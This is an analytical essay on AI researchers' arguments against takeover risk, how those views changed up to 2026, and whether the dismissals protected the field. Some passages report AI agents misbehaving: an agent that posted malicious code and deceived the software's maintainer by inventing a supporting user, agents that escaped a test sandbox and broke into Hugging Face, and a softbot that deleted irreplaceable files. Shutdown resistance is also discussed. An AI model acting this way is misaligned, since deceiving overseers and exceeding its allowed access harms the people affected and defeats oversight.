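In the top row, intelligence never exceeds 4, as Naam's argument would suggest. In the middle row it grows steadily, and in the bottom row it doubles every time. These are toy figures, but they show that rising difficulty alone does not determine whether growth stalls. Naam acknowledged that his own models left out the benefit of hardware improving over time. Even the top row ends with a machine nearly four times as intelligent as the team that built the first one, which might be enough for premise 2, depending on what "four times as intelligent" means.

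Littman was therefore wrong to claim that an intelligence explosion is demonstrably impossible. Dietterich and Horvitz's weaker claim, that complexity is a reason to doubt a runaway process, remains undecided. It counts more against Bostrom's faster scenarios than against the takeover argument as a whole.

### A philosophical assessment from 2025

Few philosophers had examined the sceptics' case in detail before 2025. That year, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed three arguments common in the media and found none of them convincing. They did not consider computational complexity or Davis's views on ethics, so their paper can be used to check only some of the verdicts above.

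What Swoboda and colleagues call the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" holds that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous machine, from declining to build it to turning it off. It resembles Davis's argument about an off switch and Dietterich's about limits on resources. Swoboda and colleagues replied that once a superintelligence exists, it could copy itself, hack into military networks or make itself so essential that switching it off would disrupt society. They derived these abilities from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which they took to include superior planning and persuasion. But the definition does not establish that such superiority is enough to overcome billions of people who object, which is what Davis had questioned.

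They had a stronger reply to the hope of stopping earlier. People would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and competitors would have to agree to hold back. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined. Both conditions are a problem for Dietterich's safeguard, which works only if every developer limits what automated designers can pass on, and for Davis's suggestion of halting research well short of human intelligence.

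The "Distraction Argument" is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this, and noted that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Their finding does not count against Dietterich and Horvitz, who prioritized nearer risks but wanted work on both. Their evidence is also about 2023 and 2024, when far more people worked on AI than in 2015.

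According to the "Argument from Human Frailty", AI is dangerous only in combination with human error or malice, so correcting those failings would make special work on takeover largely unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues answered that people may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Dietterich and Horvitz also treated bad instructions as a human failing, but did not conclude that superintelligence needed no study of its own.

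Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter. That is a reason to check the paper's reasoning, which it sets out step by step. The authors said they were reconstructing lines of thought, not the exact views of any critic, so their verdicts do not automatically apply to Davis, Dietterich, Horvitz or Littman.

### How much the format explains

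Davis's critique and the one by Dietterich and Horvitz were each about two thousand words long, and Littman's was about a thousand. A researcher quoted in a newspaper usually gets a sentence or two and no references. *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence* (Davis, 2015), the published version of Davis's review, takes up four pages of a research journal. Dietterich and Horvitz listed ten references, including Bostrom's book and Good's paper.

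In May 2015 Naam quoted Littman in an article on what AI researchers thought of the risks. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, a notice on the blog of Littman's department, kept only his remark that "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" are not realistic. The same words appear near the end of Littman's January article, after he summarizes Bostrom and discusses complexity. The notice leaves out that context, so someone who read only the notice would think he had confused Bostrom's argument with the plot of a film.

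The question researchers were asked matters, as well as the length of their answers. That October, Business Insider asked Littman and eighteen colleagues for the biggest myths about robots (Polhemus 2015, *Michael Littman Interviewed By Business Insider About Robot Myths*). A researcher asked that will naturally correct the public's mistakes instead of assessing Bostrom's premises. Kruel had earlier asked Littman how likely it was that superhuman intelligence would follow human-level AI within five years, and Littman answered 1%. That is low, but it is hard to reconcile with his later statement that an intelligence explosion demonstrably violates what we know.

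Dietterich also expressed different views in different formats. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) opened with his view that mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks were more realistic dangers than machines that run amok. In his own essay that year, he explained how an intelligence explosion might happen and how to prevent one.

He and Horvitz had published an earlier version of their magazine article in January and introduced it on a computing blog in Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The January version said that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", a line missing from the October text. Worried readers, as well as newspapers, quoted selectively. A LessWrong user quoted the January version as evidence that the two researchers were playing down the risk.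 Another user objected that the quotation stopped in the middle of a paragraph, just before the call for more work on safety. The post, now headed *(misleading title removed)*, includes the missing passage.

Lack of space explains much of the missing reasoning in short press statements, but researchers also left out reasoning when they had room for it. Littman called Bostrom's account of what a superintelligence would do "a philosophical romp" and did not discuss the superintelligence's goals. Etzioni wrote a whole essay without going beyond his calculator comparison, and the 2009 panel met for months but did not publish the rationale for its scepticism. An academic venue did not guarantee a fuller argument either. Swoboda and colleagues complained that sceptics mostly publish in the media and seldom in journals, though their bibliography omits Davis's review. But the most careful version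 of the complexity objection from 2015 is an essay Dietterich wrote for Edge, a website for general readers.

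## What the same researchers said later

Several of the researchers quoted up to 2015 have since explained or restated their views, which can help show which of their earlier reasons mattered. If a researcher says that dangerous AI is centuries away and that machines have no motives, readers cannot tell which reason he relies on until one of them fails. If he starts to worry when the expected date moves closer, he was probably relying on the date. If he starts to worry on first hearing that a machine could resist shutdown without malice, he had not engaged with that argument before. If he loses a reason but keeps his conclusion, he was relying on something else.

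Researchers' later accounts of their own views are unreliable because they depend on memory. Researchers who changed their minds may exaggerate how blind they were, while others may believe they always had their present reasons. According to Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he and his peers had assumed throughout his career that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. But in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, Hinton told Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" and expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. A remark recorded at the time is better evidence than a later memory that conflicts with it, though Field may have paraphrased Hinton loosely, or he may have been thinking of earlier decades.

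A change of mind also does not show that the takeover argument is right. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio may have overreacted to chatbots that write well, and a researcher who never changed position may be well informed or stubborn.

### Hinton's child and parents

Hinton spoke with Bostrom at a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070". When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton replied he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", he said, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

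In 2015, Hinton already doubted that people could control a superior machine. He said almost the same in Toronto in 2026, observing that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. In between, he mainly changed his estimate of the date. The Chinese writer 立平坐看云起 reports in *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (2026) that Hinton had long thought a serious threat was at least thirty to fifty years away, which roughly fits his remark about 2070. After he left Google in 2023, he spoke of five to twenty years.

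By November 2026 Hinton had been telling people that machines might become smarter than humans within ten years. His 2015 estimate would still have put this at least 44 years away, so most of the change came from revising his estimate rather than from the passing of time. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as saying that he now heard "the next 18 months" from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September. Hinton called this "terrifying", but his alarm is not independent evidence that Christiano's estimate is right.

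A new argument also influenced Hinton. He had believed that brains were better than machines until early 2023, when he concluded that digital intelligence might already be the better kind, though on a smaller scale. That conclusion concerns premise 2, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He already knew of the problem of control, which he had described to the reporter eight years earlier.

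In October 2023 Geoffrey Hinton wrote that he had left Google so that he could talk freely about the existential threat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023). But he had already voiced his doubts in front of a *New Yorker* reporter while working at Google, so his departure explains why he began to campaign better than it explains why he was worried.

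In 2015 he called himself hopeless and carried on with the research. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* reports that in the autumn of 2026, with the date closer, he told the *Guardian* that he was not a pessimist and that AI could lead to a wonderful future, though people might have been better off never developing it. By then he was also asking governments to act, which would have been hard to do while telling them that nothing could be done.

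### Bengio's account

Bengio changed more than Hinton did. In early 2015 he suggested that AI research might hit a wall of complexity, and he complained of fear-mongering. He described his change of mind in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote it partly to correct a BBC headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, a word he denied using.

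According to the essay, he used to think human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected great social benefits long before AI could become dangerous. He also recalled that human-level AI seemed so distant that researchers imagined it would be quite different from current methods, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it.

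That last reason is the objection about unknown designs, the best answer to Stuart Russell's comparison with an approaching asteroid. In Bengio's account, the objection depended on human-level AI being far off. Once he thought it might develop from methods already in use, he lost his reason for thinking it remote and much of his reason for thinking early safety work futile.

Bengio had known the argument about goals, premise 4, for several years before he began to worry in 2023, so his worry did not come from hearing it for the first time. He wrote that he read Russell's 2019 book before publication and understood "intellectually" how a machine's behaviour could depart from human intentions, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course and continued "somehow looking the other way". His comments in the 2019 Facebook debate about Russell's coffee robot confirm that he understood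 the reasoning at the time.

New AI capabilities changed Bengio's view. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had expected to require new ideas. He thought the developers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mostly used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

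Bengio also adopted Hinton's argument that digital machines with human-level intelligence would soon surpass people because they can exchange what they learn so much faster. He noted that human speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that speed, sending a network of a billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, would take about 13 years. Over a connection of ten billion bits a second, it would take 1.6 seconds. The comparison exaggerates the machine's advantage, since people pass on summaries rather than the state of their brains. Still, unlike a human teacher, a machine can give thousands of others an exact copy of a skill.

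The essay does not mention the wall of complexity, Bengio's argument against premise 2 and the only technical reason he had given *Popular Science* in January 2015. Fast copying would not remove such a wall, because a thousand machines can all be stuck on the same problem. By 2024, however, he thought that human-level systems could improve their own capabilities and in effect become a new, more intelligent species, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The wall may never have mattered much to him, or he may have forgotten it.

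Bengio also gave a psychological explanation. Accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his work, and he wrote that people who want to see themselves as good tend to dismiss such thoughts or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME it was very challenging to realize that work he had thought would be great for humanity "may actually be catastrophic".

This explanation is more credible from Bengio than from a critic guessing at his motives. His new view also seems to have gone against his wishes, since he wrote in another 2023 piece, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry. But the explanation would fit almost anyone who builds AI, whether their reasons for calm are good or bad, so it cannot show that other researchers were wrong. Bengio admitted that biases probably still affected his thinking.

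In the winter and spring of 2023, Bengio shortened his estimate of how long human-level AI would take. By his account, he then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Believing that human-level AI was far off had apparently given him a reason to put off studying the subject as well as to discount the danger. He had understood the argument in outline by 2019, but did not examine the proposed solutions closely until he thought he might need them.

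His account gives less sign that social permission played a part, since he doesn't mention fearing his colleagues' opinion. Others may have been more reluctant to speak. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence appeal to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its introduction acknowledges that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. Signing it allowed researchers who already had such concerns to voice them alongside prominent colleagues.

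Bengio had not returned to his earlier view by October 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) wrote that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, only LeCun was not deeply concerned.

### Ng's new reasons

Andrew Ng continued to dismiss takeover scenarios, but his reasons changed. In 2015 his main reasons were that evil AI was far off and that nobody could usefully work on preventing it yet. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available AI. He objected especially to proposals to license AI, which he said would "crush innovation".

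That December he told a US Senate forum that AI had about a one in ten million chance of causing human extinction over a century. Constantin (2026) recalled this figure in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, after Ng told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science".

Ng's estimate of one in ten million is remarkably confident. Someone who gives the takeover argument only a 1% chance of being sound, and extinction this century only a 1% chance even if it is, would put the risk at one in ten thousand, a thousand times Ng's figure. To reach his figure without changing the second probability, they would have to give the argument only a one in 100,000 chance of being sound. Ng's estimate also fits badly with his remark in December 2015 that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead.

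Hinton's own estimate of 10% to 20% is at least a million times higher, and it doesn't come from a calculation either. According to the Bengali-language outlet Ajker Patrika (2026), he told the *Guardian* that he meant the number to convey that the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The bus comparison reasonably explains why a risk of that size would matter, but it gives no grounds for choosing 10% over one in ten million.

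In October 2026 Ng told a conference in New Delhi that companies talk up AI's dangers to gain publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to restrict cheaper competitors. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he included talk of job losses among the fears that had been "great PR" for these companies. In 2015 he had said that fear of evil AI was a distraction from the serious problem of job losses. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that by 2026 he thought talk of extinction could distract from practical safety work.

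Some companies may well have the motives Ng described, but those motives don't explain Steve Omohundro's argument about a chess robot's off-switch, which he published in 2008, when nobody was selling chatbots. Hinton also objected in 2023 that his resignation from Google did not fit Ng's theory.

Ng made a better argument when he compared AI to aviation. Engineers cannot control aeroplanes perfectly, he said, but they have made them much safer by finding and fixing one problem after another, and "we are now in the middle of that process with AI". This gives a reason to expect that people will correct dangerous systems in time, so it addresses the takeover argument more directly than his comparison with overpopulation on Mars did. He also no longer thought the work futile, since he spoke of "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems".

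The comparison assumes that failures are survivable and that engineers can find out what went wrong. In Toronto, Christiano described a safety evaluation in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and then tried to deceive the person responsible for the software, partly by inventing another user who supported its request. This is one case, told by someone who was warning of takeover, and people did discover what the agent had done. But it shows that AI agents may be harder to inspect than aeroplanes, because an agent can try to deceive its inspectors.

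Ng kept his conclusion while his stated reasons changed, so it probably did not rest only on remoteness and futility in 2015. He may have always trusted engineers to solve such problems as they arose, but only said so later. He may also have been sure of the conclusion and less concerned with how he defended it. In New Delhi he said that "technology just doesn't work that way", which expresses his conviction but gives no reason for it.

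### LeCun's leaky sandboxes

LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents, which he called "totally preventable". In one incident that July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

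The first part of this explanation is close to what Russell and Omohundro had predicted. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Christiano said they did so because they thought the company might have useful information. If they were only trying to do what they had been asked, they caused harm by pursuing an assigned goal, without ambition or malice.

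In 2019 LeCun answered Russell's coffee robot example by trusting people to build in safeguards. His 2026 statement that many AI laboratories lacked a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity undermines that reassurance. He can still argue that the agents were far from superintelligent and that their developers can learn from the failure. But if he is right about the laboratories, he has less reason to expect them to get the safeguards right the first time.

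His view of the technology changed little. In 2014 he suspected that deep learning might stop advancing. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). In Seoul the next month he called an AI takeover science fiction. 박 (2026) quotes him in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* as saying that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity and that progress would be too gradual for a machine with superhuman powers to appear suddenly.

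Bengio took the progress of chatbots as evidence that human-level AI might be near, while LeCun thought the same chatbots were built on an approach that would not lead to it. If LeCun was calm in large part because he thought human-level AI was far off, he still has that reason, so his unchanged view does not show how he would react if he came to expect it sooner. He might stay calm even then, because his arguments about safeguards do not depend on when it arrives.

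His new company, AMI Labs, is also trying to build what he says chatbots lack, which is the ability to form a model of their surroundings and predict what will happen next. He told the Seoul audience that future robots should be able to do things they have not been trained to do. The company gives him a commercial interest in calling his competitors' method a dead end, though he doubted that method before he had the company. If AMI Labs succeeds, his case against takeover scenarios will have to depend on safeguards rather than on the limits of AI. He still accepts that safeguards are necessary, as he did in 2015, and he said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

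### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni said in the 2015 *New Yorker* profile that many of his disagreements with Bostrom were about time scale. He thought most computer scientists would see no reason why AI should not arrive in a million years, but that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." in the next five to ten. He accepted that he might be wrong and asked to see the evidence.

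In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, a conversation from the autumn of 2020, he still called fears of takeover overblown and repeated Ng's line about Mars. But he had grown tired of the speculation on both sides, so he proposed "canaries in the coal mines", early signs that AI was closer than people thought. If none of them appeared, human-level AI was still "decades, maybe even centuries" away. His main canary was a program that could choose what to learn, label its own data and decide how to measure its success. Until then, he said, machines could learn only from what people prepared for them, as baby penguins eat fish their parents have caught and chewed.

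Etzioni's proposal named observations, or "canaries", that would bring his estimate forward, which strongly suggests that his dismissal depended on how far off he thought human-level AI was. The proposal was also fairer to his opponents than his poll of AAAI fellows, since anyone could check whether a canary had died. But a warning is useful only if it comes early enough. If safety work takes 25 years and people wait to start it until a canary dies ten years before human-level AI arrives, they will finish 15 years too late.

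People can also disagree about whether a sign has appeared. John Etchemendy, who interviewed Etzioni, recalled that Etzioni had rejected the Turing test as a canary because a machine that passed it would already be truly intelligent. In the test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. By 2023, Bengio thought the best systems were essentially passing it, "at some statistical threshold". If he was right, either real intelligence had arrived or the test was easier than Etzioni supposed. Etchemendy had already argued that the test was poor because a program could pass by misleading the questioner.

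Four years after Russell answered him in print, Etzioni still described Russell and Bostrom as afraid of a "malevolent" AI. The word was Etchemendy's, but Etzioni did not correct it or discuss whether a machine might resist shutdown without malice. His interest in early signs made his view about timing easier to test, but did not bring him closer to accepting premise 4.

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, he named Rodney Brooks as someone who shared his opinion that the fears were overblown. A colleague's passing remark is weak evidence of Brooks's reasons, and shows at most that Brooks still held his 2014 conclusion. Neither Brooks's case nor Etzioni's shows how a sceptic who had dismissed takeover as remote responded to the systems that changed Bengio's mind.

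## Whether the dismissals protected the field's standing

Some critics had long suspected that AI researchers in general dismissed takeover scenarios to protect their reputation, funding and freedom to work. Bengio's admission that he had taken comfort in reassuring arguments was consistent with that suspicion. It is hard to test, because a researcher who is protecting the field may say the same thing as one who has thought the matter through. But sociologists have described how scientists protect a field in enough detail that their accounts can be compared with what these researchers said.

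### Boundary work

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists publicly distinguish science from other ways of gaining knowledge. They contrast selected features of their methods, values or training with those of a rival, often to win authority or money or to keep outsiders from interfering.

Scientists stress different features of science depending on the rival they face. John Tyndall, who gave public lectures on science in Victorian London, had to compete with clergy and engineers. He stressed that science was practical and relied on observed facts when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. A 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences made a similar switch. To resist government secrecy, it argued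 that university research was too basic to help the Soviet military much, but it also reminded legislators that American technology depended on that research.

Gieryn concluded that a profession is likely to do boundary work when it wants to expand into another's territory, exclude rivals who claim to belong, or avoid blame and outside control. AI researchers in 2014 had some reason to want the last two, because entrepreneurs and a physicist were making headlines about AI, and public alarm might have led to restrictions.

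But Gieryn thought it wrong to accuse such scientists of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, so Tyndall was choosing between true descriptions. A dismissal that protects a field may also be true and well reasoned. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists excluded the phrenologists, who judged character from bumps on the skull, partly by insisting that only trained people could assess claims about the brain. The anatomists had reputations to protect, but they were right about phrenology, and one of their allies, the philosopher William Hamilton, did experiments that contradicted a phrenological claim about the cerebellum.

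### What each explanation predicts

The researchers may have dismissed takeover scenarios because they weighed the argument and found a premise technically weak, or they may have reflexively defended the field against a threat without weighing the argument. These two explanations predict somewhat different behaviour.

| What to look for | Reflexive defence predicts | Considered judgment predicts |
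|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on who is speaking | Credentials in place of reasons | Credentials, if any, alongside reasons |
| The same idea from an insider and an outsider | A warmer reception for the insider | The same verdict on both |
| Public and private views | More calm in public | No difference |
| Use of the proponents' writings | Little | Enough to identify the disputed premise |

None of these signs reliably distinguishes researchers who were defending the field from those who had weighed the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the first group would mention credentials, and 60% of the second. If a researcher was equally likely to belong to either group, hearing them mention credentials would make the first only 1.5 times as likely as the second.

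The last sign is especially weak for press statements, since people rarely cite books in newspaper quotations. In the longer pieces, Davis, Dietterich, Horvitz and Littman all cited Bostrom, which is consistent with considered judgment. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander did describe one telling case from the press, an article in which an expert rejected the danger because smart computers "won't create their own goals", although Bostrom explains at length in his book why an assigned goal is enough to create the danger.

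### "Genuine A.I. researchers"

The plainest appeal to credentials was boundary work by a journalist, not a researcher. In *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (Popular Science, January 2015), he wrote that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. He added that only a science-fiction writer, "or someone who isn't a computer scientist", could imagine the puzzle of human-level intelligence suddenly solving itself.

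The researchers he interviewed mostly talked about machines. Dileep George of Vicarious said that nobody would create superintelligence "suddenly or by accident", which is a claim about premise 2, the step beyond human-level AI. LeCun distinguished intelligence from autonomy, as Etzioni had done a month earlier. LeCun also partly defended Musk, an outsider, by saying that people had misinterpreted Musk's exaggerated comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Bengio gave his argument about a wall of complexity. The interviews were a good opportunity to warn outsiders off the field, so these answers suggest that protecting their territory was not the researchers' main interest.

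The journalist said he had chosen them for their experience with machine learning, not their published opinions. That was a fair method, but it doesn't justify the word "genuine", because people with similar experience disagreed. Alexander's list included Jürgen Schmidhuber, a builder of neural networks, who said Stuart Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". It also included Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, who thought superintelligent slaves would become "superintelligent adversaries".

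Alexander recalled that people changed their minds about whose belief in the risk counted. Around 2007, he wrote, people told him to come back when anyone besides internet crackpots believed in it. After Gates, Hawking and Musk had voiced concern, people told him that no real expert agreed. Alexander was on one side of the dispute, and he may have been hearing from different people each time. But his account resembles Gieryn's finding that scientists redraw a boundary when a new rival appears.

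Bart Selman, the Cornell professor who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, did appeal to credentials. He told the same journalist, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that people with 20 or 30 years in the field understood "this problem of complexity and scaling" a little better than newcomers. This matches his later remark that the warnings had come from outside AI. But he also argued that more resources may achieve little when a problem grows exponentially. If each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables. Because he relied on both experience and a technical argument, his answer fits either explanation.

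### Silence and private concern

In a statement that Alexander quotes, Russell said he was finding that senior people who had never publicly shown any concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If many of them were keeping quiet to protect the field, this would be good evidence that the public dismissals served the same purpose.

Russell gave no names or numbers, however, and he was trying to persuade his colleagues, so the worried ones were the most likely to confide in him. His report also concerns people who had said nothing publicly, so it is not evidence that Ng, LeCun or Brooks told reporters something different from what they told friends. A senior researcher might keep quiet because he fears for the field's funding, but also because he has only begun to think about the subject or dislikes talking to the press.

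There is better evidence that raising the subject could be awkward. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006. He admitted that he risked "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles", so he evidently expected some colleagues to think less of him. But he was discussing the possibility of superhuman AI within 20 or 30 years, and colleagues could have had sound technical reasons to doubt that timeline.

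The most direct sign that researchers worried about money comes from *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety. He mentions a paper on people who might deliberately build malevolent AI. Some senior researchers contacted its authors because they worried about the paper's effect on the future development and funding of AI research. Yampolskiy doesn't name the researchers, and the episode probably took place after 2015. It shows that some researchers wanted less publicity for a danger, but not that they disbelieved in the danger or told the public it was unreal.

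Eric Horvitz of Microsoft expressed both calm and worry in public, though one headline had him saying only that there was "nothing to fear". A National Public Radio reporter said he compared a virtual receptionist growing into a world ruler to a kite evolving into a 747. When the reporter asked whether this made the singularity ridiculous, Horvitz said he had "mixed feelings". He thought the stakes were high enough to justify some work even if the chance was small.

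### Etzioni's softbot

Oren Etzioni treated harm from obedient machines as a serious research problem twenty years before he dismissed takeover fears. Weld and Etzioni (1994) subtitled their conference paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, "a call to arms". They took up the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's question of how people can stop a machine from harming them while it obeys their orders. In one of their examples, a user tells a "softbot", or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

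Their remedy gives the planning program two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule requires that wherever a condition holds before the plan starts, it still hold after every step. A "restore" rule requires only that it hold again when the plan ends. Dont-disturb rules take priority over the user's orders, which take priority over restore rules.

Before the softbot adds an action to its plan, it checks whether the action could break a dont-disturb rule. If the rule protects files without a tape copy, the softbot can copy a file to tape and then delete it, or look for another way to free space. If it finds no safe way, it must refuse the order.

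Using this method, the designers of Omohundro's chess robot could add a dont-disturb rule that the off-switch must keep working. The robot would then have to reject any plan that disables the switch, however many extra games it expected to win by following that plan. But Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its world, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has a predictable result. They ended by asking how to relax these assumptions. The rule would also permit the robot to persuade its owner never to use the switch, as long as the switch still worked.

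In December 2014 Etzioni wrote that dystopian visions wrongly assume a smart computer will have a will of its own. His softbot had no will of its own, yet it destroyed the files. Someone who suspects boundary work can therefore point out that Etzioni published a call for safety rules at his own society's conference, but later dismissed a related worry when philosophers and entrepreneurs raised it.

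The 1994 paper conflicts less with Etzioni's dismissal of takeover scenarios than it seems to. A commenter on SeekingEternity's post observed that the paper "wasn't about AGI or superintelligence", and someone can consistently worry that a careless program will delete files while doubting that any program will take over the world. A fairer criticism is that Etzioni had already studied how an order can lead to harm without malice, so he was well placed to see that a takeover might not require malice either.

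Concern for a field's standing does not always lead researchers to dismiss a danger. Weld and Etzioni warned that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers had a credible means of making them safe. They wanted safety research partly because they cared about the public's opinion of their field. Researchers with this concern have a professional reason to work on a danger they think the public will eventually discover, and to dismiss one they think is imaginary.

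### A letter both sides could sign

In January 2015 about seventy researchers met for three days in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss AI safety. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, invited no reporters and did not release a full attendee list, so that people could speak candidly. The institute's open letter that followed, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research on how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It has more than 11,000 signatures, according to the institute's site.

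CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists Dietterich, Horvitz, Peter Norvig of Google and both founders of Vicarious among the letter's first signatories, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Hawking. Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) printed the letter in AAAI's magazine that December, with Selman among the ten named authors.

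Such different people could sign the text because it didn't require them to accept premises 1 to 4. It concludes that the research is "both important and timely" and that there are concrete directions to pursue "today". This is premise 5, that people can do useful work in advance, applied to AI problems in general, including pitfalls such as software that breaks privacy law. The signatures are therefore good evidence that established researchers supported safety research, but almost no evidence of how many expected a takeover.

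People involved in the letter gave different accounts of its purpose. Selman told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the fears journalists were spreading and to draw attention to nearer problems. He called superintelligence "not that big of a worry for us" and thought a few people might study it, much as physicists calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, took the long-term risk more seriously, but she also said the letter was meant to show the public that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people".

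The journalist presented the letter as expressing almost no concern about superintelligence. After Musk announced his $10 million, the journalist added a note conceding that he had underplayed the institute's interest in the subject. The letter's broad wording had suited both people who wanted less alarm and people who wanted more work on superintelligence. Gieryn found a similar ambiguity in the National Academy's report, which helped the panel defend both science's independence and its budget.

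The letter is nonetheless evidence against the strongest version of the claim that researchers dismissed takeover scenarios to defend the field's standing. Established researchers signed it alongside Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had cared mainly about keeping outsiders away. Their decision to sign seems to have depended more on what the letter said than on who else signed it.

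### Ordinary reasons for caution

Discounting a warning from someone outside a field is often sensible. Most newspaper readers could not check a claim about machine learning, and a physicist's fame is a poor substitute for knowledge of it. Researchers also had reason to fear exaggeration because, as LeCun said, hype had hurt AI before. They had further reason to complain in January 2015, when CNET and the BBC covered the open letter under alarming headlines without quoting anyone who had helped write it.

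All this could make a thoughtful researcher sound defensive. She might respond to her tenth question about killer robots by saying that the people talking about them don't build AI. If a reporter printed only that, readers would learn little about her reasons for dismissing takeover scenarios.

Training in AI is more relevant to some parts of the argument than to others. Yampolskiy compared an AI researcher who comments on safety to a cement expert who is asked where to put the emergency exits. The comparison goes too far, because knowing how a system works helps in judging how it might fail. But it is fair for questions such as what a machine could do to an economy or an army, because AI laboratories give their staff little training in those subjects.

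### Russell's verdict

In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* quoted by Slate Star Codex, Russell allowed that there might be reasonable objections to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk, but added, "I have yet to see such an objection." He listed the objections he considered worst under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and attributed them to well-known AI researchers. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that horses have superhuman strength and nobody has to prove them safe.

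Those remarks deserve his scorn, but his overall verdict is too harsh. It concerns machines that are already superintelligent and badly designed, so it rightly excludes objections about dates or the speed of an intelligence explosion. But it also covers Davis's doubts about how much power intelligence confers and his suggestion of an off switch that the machine cannot reach. Both objections are reasonable, though not decisive.

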